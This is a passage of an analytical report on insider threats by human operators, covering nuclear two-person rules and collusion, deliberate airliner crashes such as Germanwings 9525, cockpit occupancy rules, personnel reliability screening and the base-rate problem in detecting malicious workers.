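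Two people can also do things that neither could do alone. In the pump example, neither the worker who can reach A and C nor the worker who can reach B and D can cause a release alone on a normal day. Together they can disable both pumps or both generators. An accomplice may be someone who is supposed to detect the attack. If the accomplice runs the check that has a 50% chance of detecting it, the overall chance of detection in the three-step calculation falls from 76% to 51%.

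Because writing enough scenarios is so hard, the IAEA suggests evaluating the measures that make collusion difficult, such as surveillance and dividing up access to areas and information. Analysts could also start from the equipment and find the smallest number of people whose combined access covers each cut set. This would show where two conspirators would be enough, though not whether those people are likely to conspire.

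Many planners may not think this is worth the effort. None of the experts in Matthew Bunn and Eben Harrell's 2014 survey rated a conspiracy of insiders a highly credible threat.

The experts may be right that conspiracies are rarer than lone acts, since anyone who tries to recruit a colleague risks being reported. But the survey collected opinions rather than counting attacks, and about a third of the crimes in RAND's hand-picked sample involved more than one insider. A conspiracy can defeat defences that would stop either member alone, so if the design basis threat leaves conspiracies out, a plant's operators may overestimate its protection even if conspiracies are rare.

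### Intent in aircraft certification

Aircraft designers use fault trees mainly to show that dangerous failures are rare enough. Section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness standards for large aeroplanes requires any catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable" and forbids any single failure from causing one. The Federal Aviation Administration interprets "extremely improbable" as about one in a billion per flight hour. Analysts reach a number this small by multiplying the failure rates of independent components. This method fails against a saboteur for the same reason it does with reactor pumps.

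In aviation, section 25.1302 requires designers, as far as practicable, to provide equipment that helps pilots manage the errors that can reasonably be expected in service. It expressly excludes errors that result from malicious intent or are made under threat of violence. Under European guidance on section 25.1309, designers must consider outside events such as lightning and bird strikes, but not sabotage. Because the rules never required it, designers have not assessed the probability of a pilot deliberately crashing. By contrast, the international standard that offshore operators use for safety instrumented systems does call for a security risk assessment.

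Certification deals with malicious acts by people other than the pilots. Section 25.795 requires cockpit doors that resist intruders and gunfire. On larger airliners, designers must separate backup systems where practicable, so that one bomb is less likely to destroy them all. European standards add protection against unauthorised electronic interference. None of these provisions covers a pilot who misuses the ordinary controls, because the pilot is authorised to use them.

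A nuclear analyst who applied the vital area method to a cockpit would find cut sets that one person could complete within seconds, and would normally try to divide the access between two people. Aircraft designers can't easily do this because either pilot must be able to land the aircraft alone if the other becomes ill. Engineers can reasonably keep a made-up probability of pilot suicide out of their calculations, but this leaves airlines, doctors and licensing authorities to manage the risk, and none of them have to meet the one-in-a-billion target.

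Commercial jets fly very roughly 60 million hours in a normal year, so an event that just met the target would happen about once every 17 years. Official investigators have attributed two airliner crashes since 2013 to a pilot's deliberate actions. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, but they give no reason to think deliberate crashes are rarer than the failures designers must prevent.

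## Does a second person stop a malicious operator?

A second person can stop a malicious operator, but only if they notice the wrong act in time and can block it, undo it or get help. Much of the nuclear industry's guidance is meant to make that possible. Airlines have a harder problem because either pilot can fly the aircraft, and so cause harm, without the other's cooperation.

### The nuclear two-person rule

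The IAEA recommends constant surveillance whenever anyone is in an inner area of a nuclear site. This is the most heavily protected part of the site, where operators keep the material best suited to making a bomb. Cameras, supervisors or co-workers can provide the surveillance. If a site relies on co-workers, it needs two people who meet several conditions.

Both people need a clear view of each other and of the material. Two technicians on opposite sides of a tank may be in the same room but unable to see each other's hands. Both also need enough technical training to recognise a wrong procedure. A security guard paired with a chemist may watch the chemist fill the wrong container and notice nothing unusual.

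The observer must also be able to report what they see safely and in time for others to prevent a theft. A worker can't do that if the only telephone is on the far side of the person they suspect. Guards have some time to respond to a theft because the thief still has to get the material out of the building. But a saboteur may be able to do the damage on the spot, so an observer may need a way to stop the act directly, such as a switch that isolates the equipment.

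Besides rotating the pairs, managers should investigate any attempt to bypass the two-person rule. A colleague who keeps offering to finish the work alone may only be kind, but a malicious insider could make the same offer to get time unobserved.

The two-person rule is weaker for work on computers. The IAEA warns that measures such as escorting, which can limit access to nuclear material, do not sufficiently protect computer systems and networks. Someone sitting beside an engineer may not recognise one harmful command among hundreds of harmless ones, and can't see what the engineer does later from another terminal.

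The US Department of Defense applies the same idea to nuclear weapons. Nobody may be alone with a weapon or certain of its components. At least two authorised people must be present, each able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. For the land-based Minuteman missiles, engineers built the rule into the launch equipment as well. Two officers must turn their switches together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A second crew in a different launch centre must normally do the same.

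Requiring two people to act is safer than having one person watch another. A missile officer can block a launch just by not turning a switch, whereas a technician who sees a colleague close the wrong valve has to recognise the problem, suspect that it is deliberate and then act. However, missile crews guard only against an unauthorised launch. They check that an order is authentic, and the president can give that order without anyone else's consent.

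### Germanwings flight 9525

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings Airbus A320 flew it into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the final report by France's air accident investigators, the BEA, reconstructs the flight almost second by second from its recorders.

The aircraft was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf and had just reached its cruising altitude of 38,000 feet when the captain left the cockpit. Less than half a minute after the door closed, the co-pilot changed the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet. The aircraft then descended on autopilot for just over ten minutes.

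About four minutes after he left the cockpit, the captain asked to be let back in, and the buzzer sounded for one second. Over the next six and a half minutes, the recorder picked up calls on the cabin interphone, knocking, a muffled voice asking for the door to be opened and finally violent blows. Civilian controllers called the aircraft 11 times on three frequencies, and a military controller tried three times. The co-pilot did not answer anyone, but the recorder picked up his breathing until seven seconds before the impact.

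Regulators had required reinforced cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In case the pilots lost consciousness, the cabin crew on this aircraft could enter an emergency code that would unlock the door after 15 seconds unless somebody in the cockpit blocked it. A conscious pilot could therefore always keep the door shut, which made sense if the person outside was a hijacker. The BEA found that regulators had not fully considered a threat from inside the cockpit when they introduced the doors or later refined the rules.

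The investigators considered several ways to let a pilot back into the cockpit against a colleague's wishes, including a fingerprint reader, a key that the departing pilot would carry, and moving the reinforced door so that the toilet was on the cockpit side. They concluded that each option would either weaken protection against attackers or add cost for little or no security benefit. They still considered an attack from the cabin the greater danger, so they did not recommend changing the doors.

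The co-pilot may have rehearsed on the flight to Barcelona that morning, when the captain left the cockpit for about four and a half minutes. The co-pilot set the selected altitude to 100 feet for three seconds, then did so repeatedly. He settled on a normal altitude setting two seconds before the captain asked to come back in. Controllers had already told the crew to descend, so the descent would not have looked strange. The aircraft transmitted its selected altitude to the ground, but French controllers' screens did not yet display it.

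A second pilot would probably have noticed the setting, but a flight attendant might not have, which is why the nuclear rule requires technical competence as well as presence. But an attendant in the cockpit on the accident flight could have helped without understanding the autopilot, by opening the door when the captain first buzzed. Unless the co-pilot physically prevented it, this would have given the captain more than six minutes to recover the aircraft.

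The BEA thought a second person's presence might also interrupt the narrowed state of mind common in someone attempting suicide. But it warned that the second person could create new security risks, and noted that pilots had deliberately crashed aircraft with a colleague beside them.

### Europe's two-person cockpit rule

Three days after the crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. EASA (2015) also allowed "other equivalent mitigating measures", so an airline could use a different measure after assessing its own risks. Under the rule, a flight attendant would usually go into the cockpit when a pilot left to use the toilet.

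A European task force supported the rule in July 2015 and asked for a review after a year. According to the BEA, the task force noted that airlines in many countries had used the procedure extensively before the crash without reporting problems. Neither EASA nor its American counterpart knew of any incident caused by a cabin crew member on the flight deck. A German task force also concluded that the rule increased safety, although the pilot and flight attendant unions suggested abolishing it.

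ECA's *Minimum Occupancy of the Flight Deck* (2016), a position paper from the European pilots' association, objected that regulators had introduced the measure without a thorough threat and risk assessment. That objection has some force, since a regulator that acts within three days can't have studied the alternatives in much detail. The paper also called the Germanwings crash an extremely rare event, which is a weaker objection because a rare event can still justify a precaution that is easy to take.

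EASA's *Summary of survey results on “Assessment of effectiveness of 2-persons-in-the-cockpit recommendation”* (2016) reports 3,784 responses, 86% of them from individual pilots. To keep the pilots' answers from dominating the results, the agency analysed a group of 268 respondents made up of airlines, authorities, trade associations and samples of individuals. In that group, 81 considered the measure effective and appropriate, 165 did not, and 22 had no opinion.

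Respondents who saw new risks most often mentioned a negative effect on security. Others worried about distraction, the cabin crew's workload and unclear instructions for the attendant. As alternatives, respondents most often suggested better medical and psychological examinations and peer support for pilots. EASA cautioned that the answers might not represent the industry. The answers were also opinions, so they could not show how often an attendant had helped or caused harm.

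EASA nevertheless cited the survey as its reason for relaxing the rule. On 21 July 2016, it replaced its first bulletin with one that let each airline decide after a risk assessment (EASA, 2016). Claros (2016), in *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy*, called the new guidance "kind of loose". It suggested that only qualified flight crew should sit at the controls, but Claros noted that only some aircraft have an easily accessible spare seat for the attendant. German airlines, including Lufthansa and its subsidiary Germanwings, dropped the rule in 2017. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that Australia's regulator referred to the European change when discussing its own policy.

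EASA reversed its position on 18 May 2026. Its *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) again recommends keeping two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, though this is still not a legal requirement. National authorities can accept an airline's decision not to follow the recommendation if the airline documents an equivalent level of safety. The recommendation doesn't apply to some flights, such as those with fewer than two cabin crew or on aircraft without a spare cockpit seat.

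The new reasons concern illness more than malice. EASA lists four serious events in which one pilot was alone in the cockpit: a Transavia flight in 2012, the LAM Mozambique and Germanwings crashes, and a Lufthansa flight in 2024. On the Transavia flight, the captain returned from a break to find the co-pilot asleep behind a locked door. On the Lufthansa flight, the co-pilot lost consciousness while the captain was out, leaving nobody in control for about ten minutes. EASA says it wants to prevent a loss of control when a lone pilot is incapacitated.

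The agency also says that experience with the rule has been good in countries that require it, including the United States, China and Japan, and at European airlines that kept it voluntarily. It judges that the rule has not introduced risks that outweigh the danger of a pilot being locked out. The bulletin gives no figures to support this and cites no case in which an attendant stopped a pilot from crashing the plane.

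The attendant's main job is to operate the door until the absent pilot returns. EASA wants attendants to have more than a year's experience with the airline and to learn how to use the oxygen masks, communicate with the pilot and respond to "obvious pilot incapacitation". They do not have to recognise a wrong autopilot setting, so the requirement falls well short of the nuclear standard. The training prepares them better for a pilot who has fainted than for one who is deliberately entering the wrong altitude.

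### Flights with someone else in or near the cockpit

In several crashes, the pilot seems to have waited to be alone, which suggests that a second person is at least an obstacle. On 29 November 2013, the co-pilot of LAM Mozambique flight 470 left the cockpit to use the toilet. Someone inside, whom investigators believed to be the captain, then selected lower altitudes three times. The recorder captured repeated knocking from somebody trying to get in. All 33 people on board died when the aircraft hit the ground in Namibia. The airline's procedures prohibited leaving one person alone in the cockpit, and Namibia's investigators listed the crew's failure to follow them as a contributing factor.

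The captain of EgyptAir flight 990 returned to the cockpit during a dive but could not save the aircraft. On 31 October 1999, he had left a relief first officer alone at the controls of the Boeing 767 over the Atlantic. The relief officer switched off the autopilot, and the aircraft went into a steep dive. When the captain returned, he tried to raise the nose and repeatedly asked the other man to "pull with me", but according to the BEA, the relief officer kept commanding the aircraft to pitch down. All 217 people on board died.

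American and Egyptian investigators disagreed about what this recording meant. Near the end, the left and right elevators (the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose) moved in opposite directions. The NTSB, which blamed the relief officer's control inputs, took this as a sign that the two men were working against each other. Egyptian investigators thought a mechanical fault in the elevator system was more likely. The NTSB examined several possible elevator failures and found none that matched the flight data. If the NTSB was right, a trained second pilot was at the controls, understood that something was wrong and still couldn't save the aircraft.

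The other crew members were in the cockpit when the captain crashed Japan Airlines flight 350 on 9 February 1982. On the approach to Tokyo, he switched off the autopilot 164 feet above the ground, pushed the nose down and put two of the four engines into reverse. The co-pilot pulled back on his controls, but the captain was pushing forward with both hands. The aircraft hit the water 510 metres short of the runway, killing 24 people. Japanese investigators attributed the captain's actions to mental illness.

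An airliner normally descends at roughly 12 feet per second on its final approach, so this one would have reached the ground in about 14 seconds even without the captain's inputs. The crew noticed but had almost no time to respond, and the aircraft's design gave the captain as much physical control as the co-pilot. In 1994, the captain of a Royal Air Maroc flight also flew his plane into the ground, killing 44 people. The co-pilot beside him could not counter his actions.

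Other people have prevented disasters too. In 2012, the captain of a JetBlue flight to Las Vegas began talking incoherently about religion and turned off the radios. When he left the cockpit, the first officer brought in an off-duty captain. The captain tried to get back in with his access code. The reinforced door kept him out, which may have saved the flight, and passengers restrained him. The aircraft landed safely.

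On 22 October 2023, an off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat of Alaska Airlines flight 2059 tried to pull the fire handles, which cut off fuel to the engines. The two pilots on duty restrained him before the engines shut down, and he left the cockpit. He later told investigators that he had taken hallucinogenic mushrooms about two days earlier and believed he was dreaming, so this may not have been a malicious act. The case supports both sides of the European argument, because the danger came from an extra person who was authorised to be in the cockpit, but two alert pilots outnumbered him and could undo what he had done.

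In the most recent case, on 30 September 2026, a flydubai flight from Dubai to Tel Aviv diverted to Saudi Arabia after a fight between its pilots. The airline has confirmed an altercation but says that investigators have not determined the cause, according to The Yeshiva World's *Flydubai Confirms Cockpit Altercation On Israel-Bound Flight, Says Motive Remains Unknown* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *Israel Nearly Shot Down Flydubai Plane Carrying 150 Israelis After Cockpit Attack*, which relies on a CBS report, reports that the co-pilot attacked the captain and the aircraft dropped about 14,000 feet. By this account, the captain fought him off and opened the cockpit door, and passengers and airline staff overpowered the co-pilot. Two off-duty pilots then helped to regain control.

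Early accounts disagreed about the pilots' nationalities, according to National Herald's *Indian-origin pilot allegedly stopped co-pilot from crashing flydubai plane*. Nobody has published an official investigation. If the account of the struggle is right, the captain survived because he could open the cockpit door from the inside, whereas the Germanwings captain was locked out.

We can't tell from these cases how often a second person stops a malicious pilot, because investigators search for crashes, and a pilot who gives up the idea because a colleague is present doesn't appear in those records. The cases suggest that a second person is most useful at cruising altitude, where there may be minutes to get help, and least useful near the ground. European rules already require both pilots to be in the cockpit for take-off and landing, so the occupancy rule applies to the part of the flight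 where a second person has the best chance of preventing a crash.

When setting medical standards, authorities accept up to a 1% risk of a pilot becoming incapacitated because the other pilot can take over. That reasoning fails if the first pilot resists, so the BEA also suggested that the accepted risk of an undetected mental disorder leading to a deliberate crash should be at least 100 times lower.

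### The arithmetic of pairs

Suppose, for illustration, that one worker in 1,000 is malicious and that a harmful act requires two people to cooperate. If managers pair workers at random and nobody influences anybody else, both workers are malicious in one pair in a million. Requiring two people therefore appears to make the plant 1,000 times safer than letting one person act alone.

Most of this benefit disappears if a malicious worker can win over an honest one. Let p be the chance that a worker is malicious and c the chance that a malicious worker can recruit or coerce an honest partner. The chance that the pair will carry out the act is:

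p² + 2p(1 − p)c

The first term covers pairs in which both people were malicious from the start. The second covers pairs with one malicious member, who could be either of the two. With p at 1 in 1,000 and c at 10%, the total is about 201 in a million, which makes the pair only about five times safer than one person.

| Chance of winning over an honest partner | Compromised pairs per million | Compared with one worker |
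|---:|---:|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1,000 times safer |
| 1% | 21 | about 48 times safer |
| 10% | 201 | about 5 times safer |
| 50% | 1,000 | no safer |

Better screening lowers the risk in both cases but doesn't change this ratio much. If only one worker in 10,000 is malicious and c is still 10%, the risk falls to 100 in a million for one worker and about 20 in a million for a pair, so the pair is still only five times safer. The second person's value depends mostly on how hard they are to recruit, threaten or fool.

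The bottom row of the table also applies to two pilots, if c is the chance that an honest pilot fails to stop a malicious one. Having two pilots doubles the chance that at least one is malicious, and either can begin a harmful act alone. The pair is therefore safer than a single pilot in this respect only if the honest pilot stops more than half of such attempts. Airlines have other good reasons for using two pilots, including workload and sudden illness.

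Rotating partners breaks up friendships that could turn into complacency or conspiracy, but it also introduces a malicious worker to more potential recruits. If each approach has an independent 10% chance of success, someone who can approach ten partners without consequences has about a 65% chance of recruiting at least one. Now suppose half of those who refuse report the approach, and a report ends the plot. Each approach then has a 10% chance of success and a 45% chance of getting the plotter caught, so even with unlimited partners the chance of eventual success is only about 18%. Rotation therefore works best where workers feel able to report a colleague.

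Outsiders can compromise both members of a two-person team at once by threatening them, as in the Northern Bank robbery of 2004. The gang held two managers' families overnight and sent both men to work the next day as usual. One of them first carried out a bag of cash, apparently as a test, and the gang then collected the rest in a van. Prosecutors accused one of the managers of helping willingly, but the case collapsed in 2008 and he was acquitted.

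The bank's safeguard failed because the same gang was threatening both men, which raised c in the formula to almost 100%. They did not have to trust each other or share a motive. A panic button might not have helped, since using it could have endangered the hostages. A check by someone the gang did not know about or could not reach would have been more useful. The IAEA recommends security training that encourages workers to report intimidation early, which might give an employer a chance to act before the threat becomes that serious.

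### When more people reduce security

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who co-wrote the 2014 guide to insider threats, argued in 2004 that adding guards could make a nuclear facility less secure. His article, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, describes three ways this can happen. An added guard may be a malicious insider. Guards may pay less attention because they expect their colleagues to notice a problem. Managers may feel so well protected that they take more risks, such as keeping dangerous material at more sites.

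If one guard in 1,000 is malicious and any guard can let attackers in without help, a site with ten guards has about a 1% chance of employing at least one malicious guard. With 100 guards, the chance is nearly 10%. The additional guards are worthwhile only if they reduce the risk from outsiders by more than they increase the risk from insiders.

The effect of adding people depends on what they can do. Suppose a site with ten guards, each of whom can open a different gate, hires ten more. If all 20 can open gates alone, the chance that at least one is malicious doubles from about 1% to about 2%. If the site instead puts them into ten pairs and requires both members of a pair to open a gate together, the chance that at least one pair is compromised is about 0.2%, a fifth of the original risk, even if malicious guards can recruit their partners one time in ten.

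Airlines can't divide up the controls in this way, so an attendant in the cockpit is closer to one of Sagan's added guards, who could be a threat themselves. Survey respondents who feared the rule would harm security made a similar argument. The record so far favours the rule, since in 2015 neither European nor American authorities knew of any incident caused by an attendant on the flight deck. A trusted visitor did endanger Alaska Airlines flight 2059, but he was a pilot and knew which handles to pull.

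The attention problem Sagan raises is harder to fix with better access rules. If both members of a pair assume that the other is checking, an insider doesn't need to recruit anyone. An inattentive partner is just as useful as a recruited one, and the insider avoids the risk that someone they approach will report them. A plant could measure this problem by having one member of a pair make a deliberate, harmless mistake and recording how often the other notices. If partners missed half of these mistakes, the plant would have little reason to believe that its pairs were much safer than people working alone.

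## Can screening find the person before the act?

Screening can find some of the problems that make people unreliable, such as heavy drinking or a serious illness, but nobody has shown that it can pick out a future saboteur. Malicious insiders are so rare that even an accurate test would mostly flag honest people. Screening also relies on what people disclose about themselves and their colleagues, and they tend to disclose less when it could end a career.

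### How reliability programmes work

Organisations that handle nuclear weapons run personnel reliability programmes, which check people before they start a sensitive job and for as long as they hold it. The US Department of Energy, which builds and maintains American warheads, calls its version the Human Reliability Program. The eCFR's *Human Reliability Program* (2004) sets out who is covered: people who handle, guard or transport nuclear explosives or the most sensitive quantities of nuclear material, and anyone who knows the weak points in the security of those shipments.

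Managers can nominate other posts for the programme, but they must first ask whether tighter controls on the work would make adding them unnecessary. This order is sensible because a worker who can't reach the material is less dangerous than one who has passed a test and can reach it.

A candidate needs a high-level security clearance and must pass drug and alcohol tests, a medical examination, a written psychological test and an interview with a psychologist. Supervisors, managers and security specialists review the results. Some candidates also take a polygraph (lie detector) test.

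Most of this screening is repeated every year. Random drug and alcohol tests take place at least once every 12 months, and the written psychological test every third year. Anyone off sick for five days in a row must see one of the programme's doctors or psychologists before returning to normal duties. Participants must report any condition they have that needs medication or treatment, and any behaviour that might make a colleague unreliable. Supervisors look for signs such as deceit, hostility, money problems, suicidal tendencies and unusual stress. The list is so broad that most people would probably match something on it during a bad year.

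A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone is unreliable must take them off sensitive work at once and bar them from the areas where the material is stored, even with an escort. The removal is temporary and is not in itself a reason to stop their pay. If officials can't resolve the concern, the senior federal manager at the site decides whether to revoke the person's certification.

The employee then has 20 working days to ask the manager to reconsider or to request a hearing before an administrative judge, where they can bring a lawyer and cross-examine witnesses. Either side can appeal to an under secretary. The employee must show that the decision was clearly wrong or the circumstances are extraordinary, and the judge must resolve any doubt against the employee. This standard is defensible when the job involves nuclear weapons, but some reliable people will lose their posts because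 of it.

Officials can reinstate someone with a drug or alcohol problem who completes an approved treatment programme, and then test them without warning for three years.

The military's programme gives more power to commanders. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) divides posts into "critical" ones, such as missile crew member, which combine access to weapons with technical knowledge of them, and "controlled" ones, such as crane operator, which mostly involve access alone. A certifying official, usually in the person's chain of command, reviews their background investigation, medical records and personnel file, interviews them, and continues to observe them. Investigators repeat the background check every five years.

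The certifying official can suspend someone for up to three months at a time, and for no more than a year in total. Permanent removal needs a second official's approval, and only the head of the military service or agency can approve a return. A person removed for alcohol use disorder must first complete intensive treatment and a year of aftercare. The Department of Defense also allows interim certification before an investigation is finished, but does not let two people with interim status form a two-person team. This makes it less likely that both members of a team have a problem investigators haven't found yet.

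The two departments don't always agree about what makes someone unreliable. The Energy Department bars people who have used a hallucinogen in the past five years or have had a flashback from earlier use. The military must remove anyone who has ever used a drug that could cause flashbacks, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025). Both departments protect the same weapons, so the difference suggests that these limits rest more on official judgement than on evidence about who causes harm.

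The company that runs a civilian nuclear plant decides who gets in, under two sets of NRC rules. The access authorisation rules require checks on identity, credit and criminal history before a worker can enter protected areas alone, and continued observation of their behaviour afterwards. The fitness-for-duty rules cover drugs, alcohol and fatigue.

### What the checks catch

In the mid-1970s, the military programme covered about 120,000 people and removed about 5,000 of them a year, or roughly 4%, according to figures the Defense Department gave Congress. The reasons included drug and alcohol abuse, mental health problems, negligence and criminal convictions. The figures show that the programme enforced its standards, but they can't show how many of those removed would have harmed a weapon if they had stayed in their posts.

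The evidence for drug testing is better because a laboratory can check the result. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule published in June, reports that 25 to 30% of drug-testing violations each year are attempts to cheat. Most of these involve submitting a substitute, such as synthetic urine. The commission wants to let plants use saliva tests in all cases, because a collector can watch someone give saliva without invading their privacy.

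Plants also have to check the laboratories by sending them disguised samples with known contents. Every year, these checks expose poor work, including failures to detect drugs. A supervisor's judgement of who is trustworthy would be much harder to check this way.

Other parts of the proposal would relax the checks. Plants currently carry out half as many random drug tests each year as they have workers. Since the same person can be picked more than once, each worker has about a 39% chance of being tested in a given year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission would halve the rate for most of a plant's own employees, which would lower their chance to about 22%. Reactor operators, guards and some supervisors would stay at the higher rate. The commission's reason is that contractors test positive two to three times as often as employees. That is a good reason to aim drug tests at contractors, but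 it is not evidence of which group is more likely to contain a saboteur.

The proposal would also end repeat credit checks and drop the annual supervisor's review for workers whose supervisors already see them often. The commission considers criminal record checks and everyday observation more useful. The proposal would require some checks less often at plants that join a government service that automatically reports new arrests. This could be an improvement, because a check every few years may leave an arrest undiscovered for a long time.

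The weapons programmes are changing too. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* simplifies the process so that officials can decide more efficiently. The Department of Energy's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026) would make the Human Reliability Program's regulations expire five years after 13 July 2026 unless the department extends them. The department planned to make this change on that date if nobody raised significant objections.

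A more basic limitation of background checks is that they cover a person's past. Leonid Smirnov had worked at his Russian plant for many years before he began stealing uranium. Bunn and Sagan point out that many thieves at other guarded sites also showed no sign of dishonesty until long after they were hired. Repeated checks can fail too. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie detector tests.

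### Pilots and the cost of telling the truth

An airline pilot needs a medical certificate from a specially authorised doctor, called an aeromedical examiner. Most airline pilots renew it every year, and older ones more often. Between examinations, pilots must judge their own health and stop flying if they become unfit.

The co-pilot who crashed Germanwings flight 9525 in 2015 had a history of depression that the authorities already knew about. According to the BEA, he had a severe episode from August 2008 to July 2009. He was then allowed to fly under a waiver that would become invalid if the depression returned.

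In December 2014, about five months after the last routine renewal of his medical certificate, the Germanwings co-pilot began to show symptoms that may have come from psychotic depression. He saw several doctors, but no aeromedical examiner. On 10 March 2015, two weeks before the crash, a private doctor diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended treatment in a psychiatric hospital. His doctors also wrote several sick notes, some of which never reached the airline. Neither he nor anyone else told the airline or the authorities about his condition, so they had no reason to stop him flying on the day of the crash.

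The BEA concluded that self-reporting had failed, and thought the co-pilot probably feared losing his right to fly. He also stood to lose income, because he had no specific insurance against becoming unfit to fly. German regulations did not make clear to his doctors when a danger to the public outweighed a patient's right to confidentiality, and a German doctor who reveals a patient's secrets without legal grounds can face prosecution.

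Requiring doctors to report dangerous pilots might have prevented the crash, since at least one doctor knew how ill the co-pilot was. But if the co-pilot had expected his doctors to report him, he might not have gone to see them. A duty to report works best when patients either don't know about it or trust that the consequences will be fair.

The US military has a partial solution for people who work with nuclear weapons and want to keep a sexual assault confidential. They must tell a designated medical official about anything that could affect that work. The official can then advise the commander to suspend them without revealing that they were assaulted. Under a similar arrangement for pilots, an airline could learn that a pilot was unfit to fly without learning the diagnosis. This would protect the pilot's privacy, but the pilot could still lose their income.

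Surveys suggest that many pilots keep health problems to themselves. Alexander Wu, Deborah Donnelly-McLay and colleagues, in *Airplane Pilot Mental Health and Suicidal Thoughts* (2016), gave an anonymous online questionnaire to airline pilots in many countries. Of the 1,848 who answered the questions on depression, 12.6% scored above the usual threshold, and 75 reported suicidal thoughts in the previous two weeks. A questionnaire score is not a diagnosis, and only about half of the 3,485 pilots surveyed completed the form. The true rate could be lower if the subject attracted pilots who were struggling, or higher if such pilots were afraid to answer.

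For *Healthcare Avoidance in Aircraft Pilots Due to Concern for Aeromedical Certificate Loss* (2022), a team led by William Hoffman, an American neurologist, surveyed 3,765 pilots in the United States. Of these, 56% said they had avoided medical care at some point because they feared losing their certificate, and about 27% said they had withheld or misrepresented information on a health questionnaire for the same reason. The pilots volunteered for the online survey, so those with a grievance against the medical system may be overrepresented. The questions also covered physical illness, not only mental illness. But even if the true rate of withholding or misrepresenting information were only a third as high, it would be about one pilot in eleven.

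A made-up example shows how a strict rule can do harm. Suppose 100 pilots develop depression in a year. If disclosure usually ends a career, perhaps 20 come forward and 80 keep flying without proper treatment. If the airline pays pilots while they recover and most can return, perhaps 70 come forward and 30 keep flying without proper treatment. Even if doctors mistakenly let five of the 70 return too early, only 35 pilots would be flying with poorly managed depression, compared with 80 under the strict rule. Whether the gentler rule is safer depends on how many more pilots it persuades to come forward, which surveys of past behaviour can't establish.

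### What regulators changed

European rules adopted in 2018 and applied from February 2021 require airlines to arrange a psychological assessment before a pilot starts flying passengers for them. Airlines must also give pilots access to a support programme and have a policy for detecting drug and alcohol misuse. Inspectors carry out random breath tests when they check aircraft at airports. A separate rule change added a fuller mental health assessment to a new airline pilot's first medical examination.

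Assessing the Germanwings co-pilot when he joined the airline would probably not have stopped him. He joined in June 2014, about six months before his symptoms returned, and the authorities already knew about his earlier depression. The support programmes are closer to what he needed, because they let a pilot talk in confidence to a trained colleague.

The United States has also made it easier for pilots to return to flying after treatment. Since 2010, the Federal Aviation Administration has allowed some pilots to fly while taking certain antidepressants, after a period of stability and a special review. In April 2024, an advisory committee made 24 recommendations, including creating a way to disclose mental health problems without punishment and reducing the requirements to report talking therapy. In September 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would require the agency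 to update its rules in response.

This approach has a precedent in HIMS, an American programme that since the 1970s has treated pilots with alcohol problems, monitored them closely and returned thousands of them to work. Alcoholism is easier to monitor than suicidal intent because tests can detect drinking. Still, the programme shows that an airline can respond to a pilot's illness without ending the pilot's career.

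These reforms target people who are ill and might accept help. They offer little protection against a healthy pilot with a political motive, who has no reason to ask for support.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose a plant has 10,000 workers, one of whom is malicious, and tests all of them. The test catches 90% of malicious people and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, which is far better than any known test for sabotage. The plant can expect 0.9 correct flags and about 100 false ones, so only about one flag in 112 is correct.

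The same test would work well for a common problem. If 500 of the 10,000 workers had an alcohol problem, it would correctly flag 450 of them and wrongly flag 95 others:

| What the test looks for | People who have it | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Malicious intent | 1 | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |
| Alcohol problem | 500 | 450 | 95 | 83% |

This helps explain why reliability programmes mostly remove people for ordinary problems. If one in 10,000 of the 120,000 people in the 1970s military programme had been malicious, there would have been 12. Even if officials had caught all 12 in a single year, those cases would have made up only about 0.2% of the removals.

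Depression is a poor predictor of which pilots are dangerous, for the same reason. The world has very roughly 300,000 airline pilots. If only 5% were depressed in a given year, that would be 15,000 people, compared with two officially recognised deliberate crashes since 2013. Grounding all 15,000 would remove many safe pilots and lead others to hide their symptoms.

A second test can help. If the plant retested everyone it flagged with an equally accurate test that made independent mistakes, it would expect about one false flag and 0.8 correct ones. The share of flags that were correct would rise to about 45%, but the chance of missing the malicious worker would also rise, from 10% to 19%.

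But the errors of different checks on the same person are rarely independent. A divorce can lead to debt, drinking and a quarrel with a supervisor, so three different checks may all be triggered by the same event. If the plant repeated the first test every year and its errors were random, nearly 10% of honest workers would be flagged at least once within ten years.

The best response to a flag therefore depends on how much that response would harm honest workers who are flagged. It may be reasonable to talk privately with 100 honest workers for a 90% chance of also talking to the malicious one, but dismissing 100 honest workers would be unfair and might create new grievances. A private conversation may not expose a determined saboteur, but it could help someone who is ill or angry before the problem gets worse.

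### Warning signs in hindsight

Some well-known figures make insiders look much easier to spot. In Carnegie Mellon University's research on computer sabotage, supervisors or colleagues had already noticed concerning behaviour in 97% of the insiders, and 92% of the attacks followed a negative event at work.

These percentages describe how known saboteurs behaved, but a manager has to judge from behaviour whether someone is a saboteur. Suppose a workforce of 10,000 includes one saboteur, and 10% of the honest workers do something in a year that a supervisor would call concerning. That is about 1,000 honest workers. Even if the saboteur is almost certain to do something concerning too, only about one in 1,000 of the people who do would be the saboteur.

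To measure how well a warning sign predicts sabotage, researchers would have to record it across a whole workforce before anyone knew who would attack. The Carnegie Mellon cases have no comparison group. Hindsight may also inflate the 97%, since colleagues who hear that someone wrecked a computer system may remember an old argument as a warning. The figures are still useful for choosing simple precautions. An employer knows when it is about to dismiss someone, so it can cancel that person's passwords the same day without judging whether they are dangerous.

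Warning signs are more useful when honest people rarely show them. If a sign were 1,000 times as common among attackers as among everyone else, seeing it would raise a one in 10,000 chance that someone is an attacker to about one in 11, which would justify a serious investigation.

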